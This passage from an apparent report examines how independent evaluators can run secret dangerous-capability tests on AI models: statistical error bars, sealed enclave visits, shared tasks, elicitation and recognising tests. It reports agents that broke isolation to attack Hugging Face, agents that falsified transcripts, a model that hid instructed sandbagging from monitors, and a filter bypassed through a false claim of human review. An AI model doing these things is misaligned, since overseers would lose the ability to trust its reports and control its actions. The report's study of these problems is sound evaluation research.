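Repeated attempts at a task also form a group. If B ran each of its 50 tasks ten times and treated the 500 results as independent, it would report an interval of 36 to 44 per cent, which is far too narrow. Repeats average out the randomness in the model's answers, but they do not reduce the uncertainty from having chosen only 50 tasks. In Miller's example, where the questions' difficulty is evenly spread, asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third, and no number of repeats cuts it by more than two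 thirds. Seah and colleagues found a similar pattern in practice, with uncertainty falling over the first five attempts and changing little between five and ten.

*evalci* (2026) packages these methods as a software library, along with corrections for testing many things at once. It works from a table with one row per task. An evaluator can keep this table on its own machines and needs to release only the score, the standard error, and the numbers of tasks and groups.

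### False alarms across many sites

If any one evaluator can raise an alarm, every additional evaluator is another chance of a false one. Suppose a model's true success rate is exactly at the threshold in every subject, and each evaluator sets its alarm so that chance alone triggers it 5 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among N evaluators is

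1 − 0.95^N

That is 14 per cent for three evaluators and 40 per cent for ten.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted rate by the number of evaluators. Three evaluators would each get a limit of 1.7 per cent, and ten would get 0.5 per cent. This keeps the overall rate at or below 5 per cent even if the errors are not independent. However, evaluators also miss more real dangers. The table shows this for B, assuming that the model's true success rate on cyberattacks is 40 per cent and the 50 tasks are independent.

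| Number of evaluators | False-alarm limit for each | Successes B needs for an alarm | Chance that B misses the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 19 | 34% |
| 3 | 1.7% | 20 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 22 | 67% |

B's 20 successes are just enough to raise an alarm when there are three evaluators, but too few when there are ten. Inviting seven more organisations to test other subjects would so stop B from raising the alarm, even though the model would be just as capable of cyberattacks. A larger test is a better way to limit false alarms. With 200 tasks, B would miss the danger less than 3 per cent of the time, even under the limit for ten evaluators.

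Whether to correct depends on what follows an alarm. If an alarm stops a release for months, a 40 per cent chance of a false alarm is hard to accept. If it only leads to a second run on reserve tasks, the organiser may prefer to skip the correction so as to catch more real dangers. The agreement would have to provide for that second run.

Requiring two of the three evaluators to agree would cut false alarms to 0.7 per cent, but it would be a bad rule here because it would miss a model that is dangerous only in cyberattacks unless A or C also raised a false alarm. That happens less than 10 per cent of the time.

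Several scores that each fall just short of their alarm lines can still be useful when combined. Suppose that, on each of the three tests, a model exactly at the threshold would score as high as this one only 8 per cent of the time. No evaluator raises an alarm at the 5 per cent level. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine such results, multiplies the three probabilities and calculates how often chance would produce a product that small. Here the result is 1.9 per cent, which is good evidence that the model is above the threshold in at least one subject but doesn't show which. The method works only if the tests are independent.

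### Finding tasks that two tests share

Secret tests can overlap without their owners knowing. Two evaluators may take questions from the same textbook, build tasks around the same software flaw or buy prompts from the same supplier. Their results then agree partly because their tests share material.

Suppose two evaluators have 200 tasks each and share 100 of them. If the model gets the same score on each shared task at both sites, the average of the two evaluators' scores is only as precise as a score from about 267 independent tasks, not 400. Overlap also makes it more likely that both evaluators will raise a false alarm. If each has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, both would raise one 0.25 per cent of the time with independent tests, but up to 5 per cent of the time with identical tests.

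Private set intersection lets two evaluators find shared tasks without showing each other the rest. One common version works as follows:

1. A and B tidy their texts in the same way, for example by removing capitals and extra spaces. They convert each task into a number with the same hash function.
2. A raises each of its numbers to a secret power a, keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large prime, and sends the results to B. B does the same with its own secret power b.
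3. Each raises the numbers it received to its own secret power, shuffles them and sends them back.
4. A task that both hold has now gone through both powers, and the order of the powers makes no difference. Equal numbers therefore mean equal tasks.

For example, suppose the prime is 23, a = 3, b = 7, and a shared task hashes to 5. A sends 10, which B turns into 14, and B sends 17, which A also turns into 14. A different task that hashes to 6 ends up as 4. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can feasibly work out the secret powers.

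Exchanging plain hashes would be simpler, but B could then check any number of guesses against them, as with hashed answers. When the hashes are raised to secret powers, B can check only the questions it enters in the exchange. B could still enter guesses, so both parties should use the lists whose hashes they logged before the visits.

The shuffling in step 3 hides which tasks the two tests share, so both parties learn only how many there are. The count is enough to correct the error bars. To remove duplicates, they have to skip the shuffle, and each then learns which of its questions the other also holds. The nuclear laboratory might refuse, since a match would reveal part of a classified test.

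The method finds only exact copies. "What is the boiling point of water at sea level?" and "At what temperature does water boil at sea level?" have unrelated hashes, so they never match, and neither would a question and its translation. A count of zero therefore rules out only word-for-word copies. Two tests written from the same textbook could still overlap heavily.

Evaluators can find more shared tasks by comparing labels instead of texts. Many software flaws have a public catalogue number, so evaluators could use those numbers to match two sets of cyberattack tasks. They could also put both tests in a secure enclave, where a language model compares the tasks by meaning and releases only an estimated count of matches. That estimate would depend on the model's judgement, and the laboratory's questions could not be put in the enclave.

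### The safety institutes' joint exercises

Testers can get different scores from the same model even when they use the same public questions. The best evidence for this comes from the network of government AI safety institutes. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network now has ten members and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

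In autumn 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published their results on a school mathematics test and a reading test. The reading results are F1 scores, which combine two measures of how well the model's answer matches the correct one.

| Institute | Mathematics (GSM8K), per cent correct | Reading (SQuAD2.0), F1 score |
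|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, then 96.2 after debugging | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 |

On the mathematics test, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the US even used the same examples, yet their first scores differed by 6.5 points. The institutes shared code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the differences to limits on answer length and how their programs extracted the final answer. Evaluators with secret tests could not share those logs, so they might mistake a fault in how the test was run for a difference in the model's ability.

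The differences on the reading test came from deliberate choices. The US institute asked the model to reason first and spent extra time improving its prompts, while the other two gave basic instructions. The scores spread over 9.4 points, which the standard errors of under half a point cannot explain because they do not cover the testers' own choices. A change of that size would move Evaluator A's 15 per cent nearly to the threshold.

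The next exercise, which ended in early 2025, tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. An AI judge and human annotators graded the same answers (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The judge marked 41 of one model's 400 Japanese answers as unacceptable, while the humans marked 81. For the other model, the judge marked 11 and the humans marked 30. Often the model had begun with a warning and then given the harmful information anyway, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning.

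The human graders could see which model had answered and what the judge had decided, which may have biased their verdicts towards the judge's. They also disagreed with one another. When a model gave similar answers in English and French about disabling copyright protection, the French annotator considered the details usable and the English one did not. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) calls for more detailed grading rules. It also reports that agreeing on prompts before the cybersecurity tests saved time in reviewing the results.

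In the third exercise, in 2025, the UK, EU and Australian testers ran two open models on Intercode and Cybench. They agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and each varied different settings. This design measures the effect of settings rather than differences between testers. Seah and colleagues found that raising the sampling temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 cut one model's average score on Intercode by about 39 per cent, while the other model was much less sensitive, although their closing list of findings reverses which model was more sensitive. Changing the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect in the main analysis.

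The rule for counting successes can matter as much as the settings. On 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. An evaluator who counts a task as solved if one attempt in ten succeeds will report a much higher success rate than one who averages the attempts.

Faulty test environments also lowered the scores. A keyword search found signs of them in 40 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 13 per cent of the other's. In one task, the instructions named a file that did not exist, which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. A capable agent could often work around such faults, so the search probably overstates their effect. Someone has to read the transcripts to tell whether a fault caused a failure, and only the evaluator can do that when the test is secret.

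The evidence is limited to three published joint exercises, and most of the models and tests in them were public. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Singapore, for example, ran the language tests for everyone, and Japan and Australia repeated some of the runs. Having one institute run the tests keeps the procedure consistent, but evaluators with secret tests each have to run their own, so their scores may well vary more.

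### Anchor tasks and a common reference model

Anchor tasks are a small set of harmless tasks that every evaluator runs on the same model, alongside its secret test. Each evaluator uses its real prompts, tools and grading program, so the anchors can reveal differences that a simple check of the installation would miss. The mathematics test served this purpose in 2024. Because the tasks are harmless, evaluators can share the logs to find the cause of any difference.

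A few dozen anchors will expose a broken tool but not a subtle fault. On 50 tasks, the 6.5-point gap between Singapore and the US would amount to about three answers. Several hundred short questions and a few long tasks for agents would be more useful. The organiser also has to replace anchors regularly, since a model that has memorised them will score well at every site, even where the set-up is poor.

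Evaluators can check their grading the same way, by all grading one shared set of harmless answers, including borderline ones. This reveals any evaluator who is much stricter or more lenient than the others. Neither kind of anchor shows how hard the secret tasks are, or whether an evaluator has overcome the model's refusals on dangerous tasks.

A common reference model gives some idea of difficulty. Every evaluator runs its secret test on the same older model as well as the new one. If the older model's weights are public, an evaluator can do this on its own machines without protecting anyone else's secrets. The results might look like this:

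| Evaluator | New model | Reference model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 200 | 28 of 200 | 1 point |
| B | 20 of 50 | 19 of 50 | 2 points |
| C | 24 of 400 | 2 of 400 | 5.5 points |

B's 40 per cent now looks like weaker evidence about the new model. Either B's test is too easy for a 25 per cent threshold, or the reference model, which anyone can download, is already dangerous. C's 6 per cent is the lowest of the three scores and still below the threshold, but it is the clearest sign of a new ability because it is twelve times the reference model's score.

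Both models attempt the same tasks, so an evaluator should compare their scores task by task. Miller shows that this reduces the variance of the difference whenever the same tasks tend to be hard for both models. Even then, small tests can reliably detect only large differences. In one of Miller's examples, a test of 198 questions can reliably detect a difference of at least 13.2 points if each model answers each question once, or 7.5 points if each answers ten times. On the same assumptions, B's 50 tasks would need differences of at least about 26 points and 15 points, respectively.

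The comparison also depends on putting equal effort into testing each model. If B spends three weeks finding good prompts for the new model and reuses them on the old one, part of any difference will come from the prompts. The evaluators should agree on how much work to put into each model, and keep the reference model's files and settings fixed between rounds.

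## Whether the method serves dangerous-capability evaluations

A score reflects the tester's effort as well as the model's ability. An evaluator who asks a dangerous question once, gets a refusal and records a failure has learned little about what the model knows. In a sealed visit, the test runs in an enclave, both sides approve the code beforehand, and only agreed results come out. These rules protect everyone's secrets but limit how hard the evaluator can try, which weakens some kinds of test much more than others.

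| Type of test | What a sealed visit permits | What it blocks or hinders |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions with automatic grading | The whole test; only a score has to leave | Spotting refusals and leaked clues, unless the program reports them |
| Open answers that experts read | Sending encrypted answers to the evaluator's experts | Follow-up questions to the model |
| Long agent tasks with tools | Runs in a closed practice network | Repairing tools midway; using the real internet |
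| Tests that train the model further | Training a copy that the enclave then deletes | Training methods the developer has not approved |
| Studies with human participants | Conversations that the developer cannot read | Keeping the tasks secret from the participants |

### Fixed questions and refusals

The non-profit's virology questions are the easiest case, because a program can ask them, grade the answers and return one number. But even a simple test can mislead if nobody reads the answers.

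OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of 60 unpublished multiple-choice questions on the practical know-how needed to create a biological threat. OpenAI wrote the questions with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. It set the danger threshold at 80 per cent, the score obtained by taking experts' most common answer to each question. Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 63.3 per cent, but it refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90 per cent.

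SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, instead excludes refused questions from its calculations. If refusals account for the whole gap between OpenAI's two figures, SecureBio's rule would give 63.3/73.3, or about 86 per cent. Both adjusted scores are above the danger line, but the raw score is well below it, so a sealed program that returned only the number of correct answers would have made the model look safe. The program should therefore count refusals separately, and the evaluators should agree beforehand how to treat them.

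A "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, avoids much of this problem, but it does not always score higher. When OpenAI tested how well Astra could predict the effects of mutations on a human protein, the ordinary version scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version scored 0.35, where 1 is perfect. An evaluator with enough time should therefore test both.

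Reading transcripts can also reveal faults in the test itself. In another of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to find which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one always did, but the instructions did not say so. Some interim versions of the model inferred this from a setting whose name contained "single_true". The score alone would not have revealed the problem, but OpenAI found it in the transcripts, and it contributed to the decision to retire the test.

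### Expert grading and long agent tasks

A sealed visit can handle open-ended answers if the evaluator's own experts may read them, as AVERI's staff did in the Gemini pilot. However, the experts lose the chance to question the model further about an odd answer.

Expert review can change how a high score should be interpreted. On a SecureBio test of getting around biosecurity screening, Astra's helpful-only version produced the first answer to earn full credit on both grading criteria. SecureBio's experts then found possible problems with the plan's efficiency and reliability, so it was uncertain whether the plan would work in practice.

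Long agent tasks are harder to run in a sealed enclave. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, reports that current agents can complete some tasks that would take people weeks. During such a run, a tool can break or an agent can spend hours acting on a misunderstanding, and the evaluator cannot step in if the enclave releases nothing until the end.

Automatic grading is also less reliable for agents than for multiple-choice questions. SEC-bench Pro tests whether a model can find security flaws in the software that runs web pages' code. OpenAI found that the public grading program did not reliably distinguish the intended flaw from others a model might trigger, so the company added a second agent to read the transcripts and check whether repairing the intended flaw stopped the attack. In a sealed visit, that agent would also have to run inside the enclave.

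Some results should be disclosed. OpenAI built a hacking test from vulnerabilities disclosed after the end of Astra's training data, and during the test Astra found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities. OpenAI is reporting them to the software's maintainers. If an enclave had released only a score, nobody could have warned the maintainers. The institute in the opening case would need permission to examine its agents' successful attacks, and a rule for reporting any real flaw to the software's maintainers before the joint release.

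A visiting agent is also a risk to its host. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another joined an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

### Further training and human participants

Some evaluators train a model on dangerous material to see how quickly it learns, or to recover abilities that safety training has hidden. Charnock and colleagues consider this more reliable than questions alone for estimating the upper limit of a model's abilities. An enclave can hold both the training data and the altered copy of the model.

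Hardware is a bigger obstacle. Training all of a model's weights commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, compared with one or two for running the model. Training a model with a trillion weights would therefore need about 16 terabytes, or fifteen machines with eight H200 processors each. An evaluator can instead train a small add-on and leave the original weights unchanged, which needs far less memory but may recover less capability. Training also takes trial and error, and the developer would have to approve each new method.

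Studies with human participants fit the federated method worst. In an uplift study, researchers randomly divide people into two groups, give one group the model and the other only ordinary resources, and compare how many in each complete a task. These studies come closest to testing what matters most, whether the model helps people do something they otherwise could not. As a precaution, OpenAI treats Astra as highly capable in biology, and it acknowledges that further laboratory studies with people might change that conclusion.

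An enclave could hide the participants' conversations from the developer, but the participants have to know the tasks. Researchers need about 80 people in each group to reliably detect a rise in the success rate from 20 to 40 per cent, so the secrecy of the tasks depends on 160 people keeping to their agreements. The study may also last weeks or months, and the developer would have to keep the same version of the model available throughout.

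### Why elicitation is the hardest part

Elicitation is usually a loop in which the evaluator runs a few tasks, reads the transcripts, works out why the model failed, changes the prompt or a tool, and tries again. A model may fail at a cyberattack because it lacks the skill, because a tool returned an error, because it gave up early, or because it quietly avoided the dangerous step. All of these can produce a score of zero, so the evaluator needs the transcripts to tell them apart.

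In a strictly sealed visit, the evaluator can't revise its prompts after seeing how the model responds, because both sides approve the code beforehand. Suppose the model succeeds at a dangerous task 15 per cent of the time with the institute's first prompt, but would succeed 40 per cent of the time with a better one. If the danger threshold is 25 per cent, the institute reports a safe result, and a larger test with the same prompt would only make it more confident in the wrong answer. OpenAI acknowledges that its results are a lower bound, since more prompting, further training or longer runs could reveal greater capabilities.

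Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access, which show how much of this work a developer might allow. They match the levels to three standards in the EU's code of practice: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answers and raw reasoning; helpful-only versions; safety filters on or off | System prompt, topics left out of training, list of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
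| 2 | Also training on the evaluator's data, control of sampling, token probabilities | Also the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
| 3 | Also internal activity and custom training methods | Also full internal test reports and details of the training data | More than 20 business days | Release decisions that depend on the result |

A sealed visit can provide the first level of model access with existing technology, and much of the second if the developer approves the code. The third level is further off. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried this level of access on a closed model. Pour Demain's later run of GLM-5.1 showed that an enclave can hold the necessary tools, though the tools slowed the model considerably. The information in the third column doesn't require an enclave, because the developer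 can send the documents under a contract.

Time is a more immediate problem. The opening case gave the institute 10 business days, the laboratory 15 and the non-profit 5, all fewer than the 20 that the EU code considers appropriate for most evaluations. Giving each evaluator 20 days would take twelve weeks if the visits ran one after another, two weeks past the agreed deadline, but only four weeks if they ran at the same time. This is a strong reason to run them at the same time, even though the developer would then have to protect three copies of the weights.

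In practice, evaluators often get less. Charnock and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo had three days with Astra, and could see the model's reasoning on only two of them. If attestations and code review took up half of such a short window, a sealed visit could leave the evaluator worse off than an ordinary interface would.

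### Practice models, revisions and cleared readers

Evaluators can do part of the work before the visit on a stand-in model. PySyft already lets a developer supply a mock version for practice. A mock that returns random text will expose a broken tool or a grading program that cannot read the answers, but evaluators cannot use it to learn which prompts work. The developer's previous model, or a capable public one, would be more useful.

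A prompt that works well on one model may work poorly on another. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) looked for questions that best reveal whether a model can recognise a test. Some that worked well on one model did no better than chance on others. These questions had a narrow purpose, but the result suggests that doing all the elicitation on a stand-in model is risky.

Allowing a fixed number of revisions would restore some of the evaluator's ability to read answers and improve its prompts. The non-profit could set aside 50 of its 200 questions for practice and try up to ten prompts on them inside the enclave, reading the answers each time. It would then run the best prompt once on the other 150. If the model gets about a quarter of the questions right, using 150 questions instead of 200 raises the standard error from 3.1 to 3.5 percentage points, a small loss of precision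 in exchange for better prompts. If the non-profit instead used the same questions to choose the best of ten equally good prompts and to report the score, luck alone could raise the score by up to about five points.

The developer can avoid reviewing every revision by approving a program that reads its prompts from a file. The evaluator can then change the file but not the program. A token limit would stop the evaluator from using the visit for unrelated work. For agent tasks, new tools are code and would need further approval, so the evaluator should bring a wide selection from the start.

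The most valuable compromise is to let cleared staff read the outputs. The evaluator's staff already know the questions, so letting them read the transcripts exposes nothing new about the test. The developer risks more, because the transcripts may contain the model's raw reasoning. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, its private report contained more than a hundred excerpts of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed it to publish only thirty, citing intellectual property. A developer with the same concern could let a few named people read the reasoning in a secure room and take away only their notes.

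Transcripts are not always accurate either. METR found that agents had made small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, making it look as though they had run a different command. An enclave should therefore record an agent's commands somewhere the agent cannot access.

### Recognising a test without having seen it

Keeping the questions secret stops a model from memorising them, but the model could still detect that it is being tested and might then behave differently.

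Li and colleagues measured how well current models can tell tests from real use. They asked 12 models to sort 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Their main measure is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best.

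The figures measure how well models can recognise a test when asked directly, but not how often they consider the question unprompted or whether they act on the answer. Many of the tests were public, so some models may have recognised familiar material. A secret test might therefore be harder to spot, but keeping the questions secret does not make the situation realistic. The UK institute built a new simulation for Astra, in which the agent worked on hard cybersecurity problems and appeared to have internet access by accident. Astra often raised the possibility of a simulation in its reasoning, and sometimes pointed out real inaccuracies in it.

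Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of hazardous runs in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39 per cent of the other hazardous runs. The two other open-weight models showed the same pattern. But an obvious hazard could make a model both more likely to mention a test and more likely to act safely, so the comparison does not prove that recognising a test caused the safer behaviour. In one run, the model's reasoning described refusal as possibly the "correct" response to a simulated test, but the model then carried out the unsafe instruction.

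Experiments that change the reasoning itself are better evidence. According to the overview in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Knecht and colleagues inserted or removed remarks about being tested and found at most small effects on open-weight models' answers. Schoen and colleagues had earlier found that similar changes affected how often models took covert actions. Deckenbach and colleagues suggest that a model can also learn about tests during training and behave more safely as a result without ever mentioning them, an effect that counting remarks in the reasoning would miss.

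Apollo found such remarks in 41 per cent of Astra's runs at one setting and 51 per cent at the highest. Given these rates and the short testing period, it concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes a similar audit, TRACE, which checks whether the model recognises that it is being tested and then makes a restricted safety claim instead of giving a capability score. For instance, the non-profit might report that the model failed its virology questions under test conditions, and make no claim about how it would answer a real user.

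An evaluator can measure how well the visiting model tells tests from real conversations without disclosing any confidential material. Li and colleagues' software works with any test written for Inspect, a common evaluation framework. The model could classify a mix of the evaluator's transcripts and real conversations inside the enclave, and only its score would need to leave.

Secrecy does help in one case, when a model could otherwise look up the answers. *The Evaluation Differential* describes a model that guessed it was taking BrowseComp, a public test of web research, and used that same skill to get around the measurement. If the test is secret and the enclave has no internet access, a model that correctly guesses it is being tested still can't look up the answers.

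### Underperforming on purpose

Most of those experiments concern how a model tends to behave. In a capability test, the greater worry is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its ability. A model could do this if its developer trained it to, or if it had learned that high scores on dangerous subjects lead to restrictions.

OpenAI tested whether it could catch Astra sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. It told the model to underperform on 400 multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a public test of dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed the same drop. OpenAI then told both models to hide the sandbagging, while another model read their reasoning for signs of it. This monitor caught nearly every case with the older model, but fewer than 11 per cent with Astra. OpenAI's regular monitoring system,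 which saw the models' full output, caught almost none from either.

Both models were following instructions, so the experiment shows that Astra can hide underperformance but doesn't measure how often it would do so unprompted. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if Astra tried to hide underperformance. An evaluator inside an enclave, with less time and fewer tools, would be unlikely to do better.

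Adding evaluators does not solve the problem, because all three test the same weights. If the model underperforms whenever it recognises a question about weapons, all three scores may be low, and their agreement would be weak evidence of its real ability.

To study ways of recovering hidden abilities, researchers train "password-locked" models to show an ability only when the prompt contains a certain password, then try to bring out the ability without it. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), the main recovery methods use prompts or further training. Detectors that read a model's internal activity work better on some models than on others and struggle with types of deception they were not built for. Charnock and colleagues place further training at their second level of access and full access to internal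 activity at their third. A sealed visit limited to questions and answers would rule out both.

### How governments and developers protect secrets now

Most current arrangements rely on contracts, clearances and personal trust, and use technology mainly to protect the weights. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK institute have tested models before release, jointly and separately. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the company gave them: model versions with no, partial and full protection, the design of its safeguards, known weaknesses, and the live scores of its safety filters. The list does not include weights, so Anthropic probably kept them behind its interface. Formal agreements protected the documents. Anthropic does not mention any technology that hid the institutes' prompts from the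 company.

METR's investigation at OpenAI depended on physical access and contract terms. Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and examined more than a thousand transcripts. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except the general scope and terms of the work. In return, METR could state whether the removals had affected its conclusions.

Government secrecy rules provided most of the protection when the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) tested Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The tests began in April 2024, and Axios reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The classified facility and the staff's clearances protected the agency's questions. Anthropic used its partnership with Amazon's cloud business for the project, but neither company has published how they protected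 the model's weights in the top secret environment.

The two sides later needed to share some knowledge to build their nuclear filter. The agency wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that Anthropic could receive, then checked the filter's results on Anthropic's artificial conversations. The filter caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful ones and raised no false alarms. In this part of the project, choosing what to reveal was enough to protect the secrets without special hardware.

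Trust between organisations can also end suddenly. In February 2026, President Trump directed federal agencies to "immediately cease" working with Anthropic's technology. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, noted that the order could affect the nuclear work. An enclave would not have prevented the order, but an evaluator has more to lose from one like it if its access depends on a single close relationship.

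The US government has since sought earlier access to models from all the leading developers. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give it the most capable models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Thirty days is 20 to 22 business days, about the same as the EU code's figure. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether technology, clearances or contracts protect either side's secrets.

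In December, Reuters reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Auditors who examine a company's internal controls need its records more than its model weights, and confidentiality agreements usually protect records. These auditors may never handle a secret test question, but they could still check whether a developer kept its agreement with the evaluators, for example by confirming that it released the version the evaluators had tested.

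### Sealed checks or close access

Supporters of sealed testing can argue that it is ready for a first layer of checks. The Gemini pilot ran secret prompts on a secret model, and a test with fixed questions needs little more than that. Once the parties have approved the code, they can repeat the test on every update, which no team of experts could do by hand. Sealed testing would also let organisations without close ties to a developer run tests, including those whose findings the developer might not welcome.

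Public tests are also becoming less useful. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspects that memorization inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. Trask and colleagues cite a developer that tried 27 private versions of its models on a public leaderboard and published the best result. A secret test with one scored run would prevent developers from picking their best result in this way.

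The argument for close access is that skilled testers can find weaknesses when they are able to keep trying. Government testers got past Anthropic's filters by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the content. They also built a universal jailbreak, a method that works on many different harmful requests, by disguising the conversation. Anthropic redesigned its safeguards in response. The testers had used filter scores and daily contact with Anthropic's engineers to tailor such attacks to the company's defences. A fixed set of questions written in advance would probably not have included them. METR's first visit to OpenAI lasted two days, and METR was invited back twice because its early reports had raised questions and noted gaps in the data.

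Anthropic is an interested party in its own account, and nobody ran a comparison in which equally skilled testers had less access. The account also concerns safeguards more than underlying abilities. But it fits the evidence from Astra, where reading transcripts changed the interpretation of several scores.

A high score in a sealed test is good evidence that a model is dangerous, because the evaluator kept the questions secret and poor elicitation can only have lowered the score. A low score is much weaker evidence of safety, since poor elicitation may explain it. It therefore makes sense to give every new version a sealed test first, and to require close access before release if the score comes near the danger threshold or the model is much more capable than its predecessor.

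The evaluators would need to set a separate threshold for requiring close access, below both the danger threshold and the emergency alarm. If the non-profit's danger threshold is 120 correct answers out of 200, it could require close access at 90 or more. That margin of 15 percentage points would cover the 9.4-point spread between three safety institutes that gave the same model the same reading test, but it falls just short of the 15.9 points that Astra could hide when OpenAI told it to.
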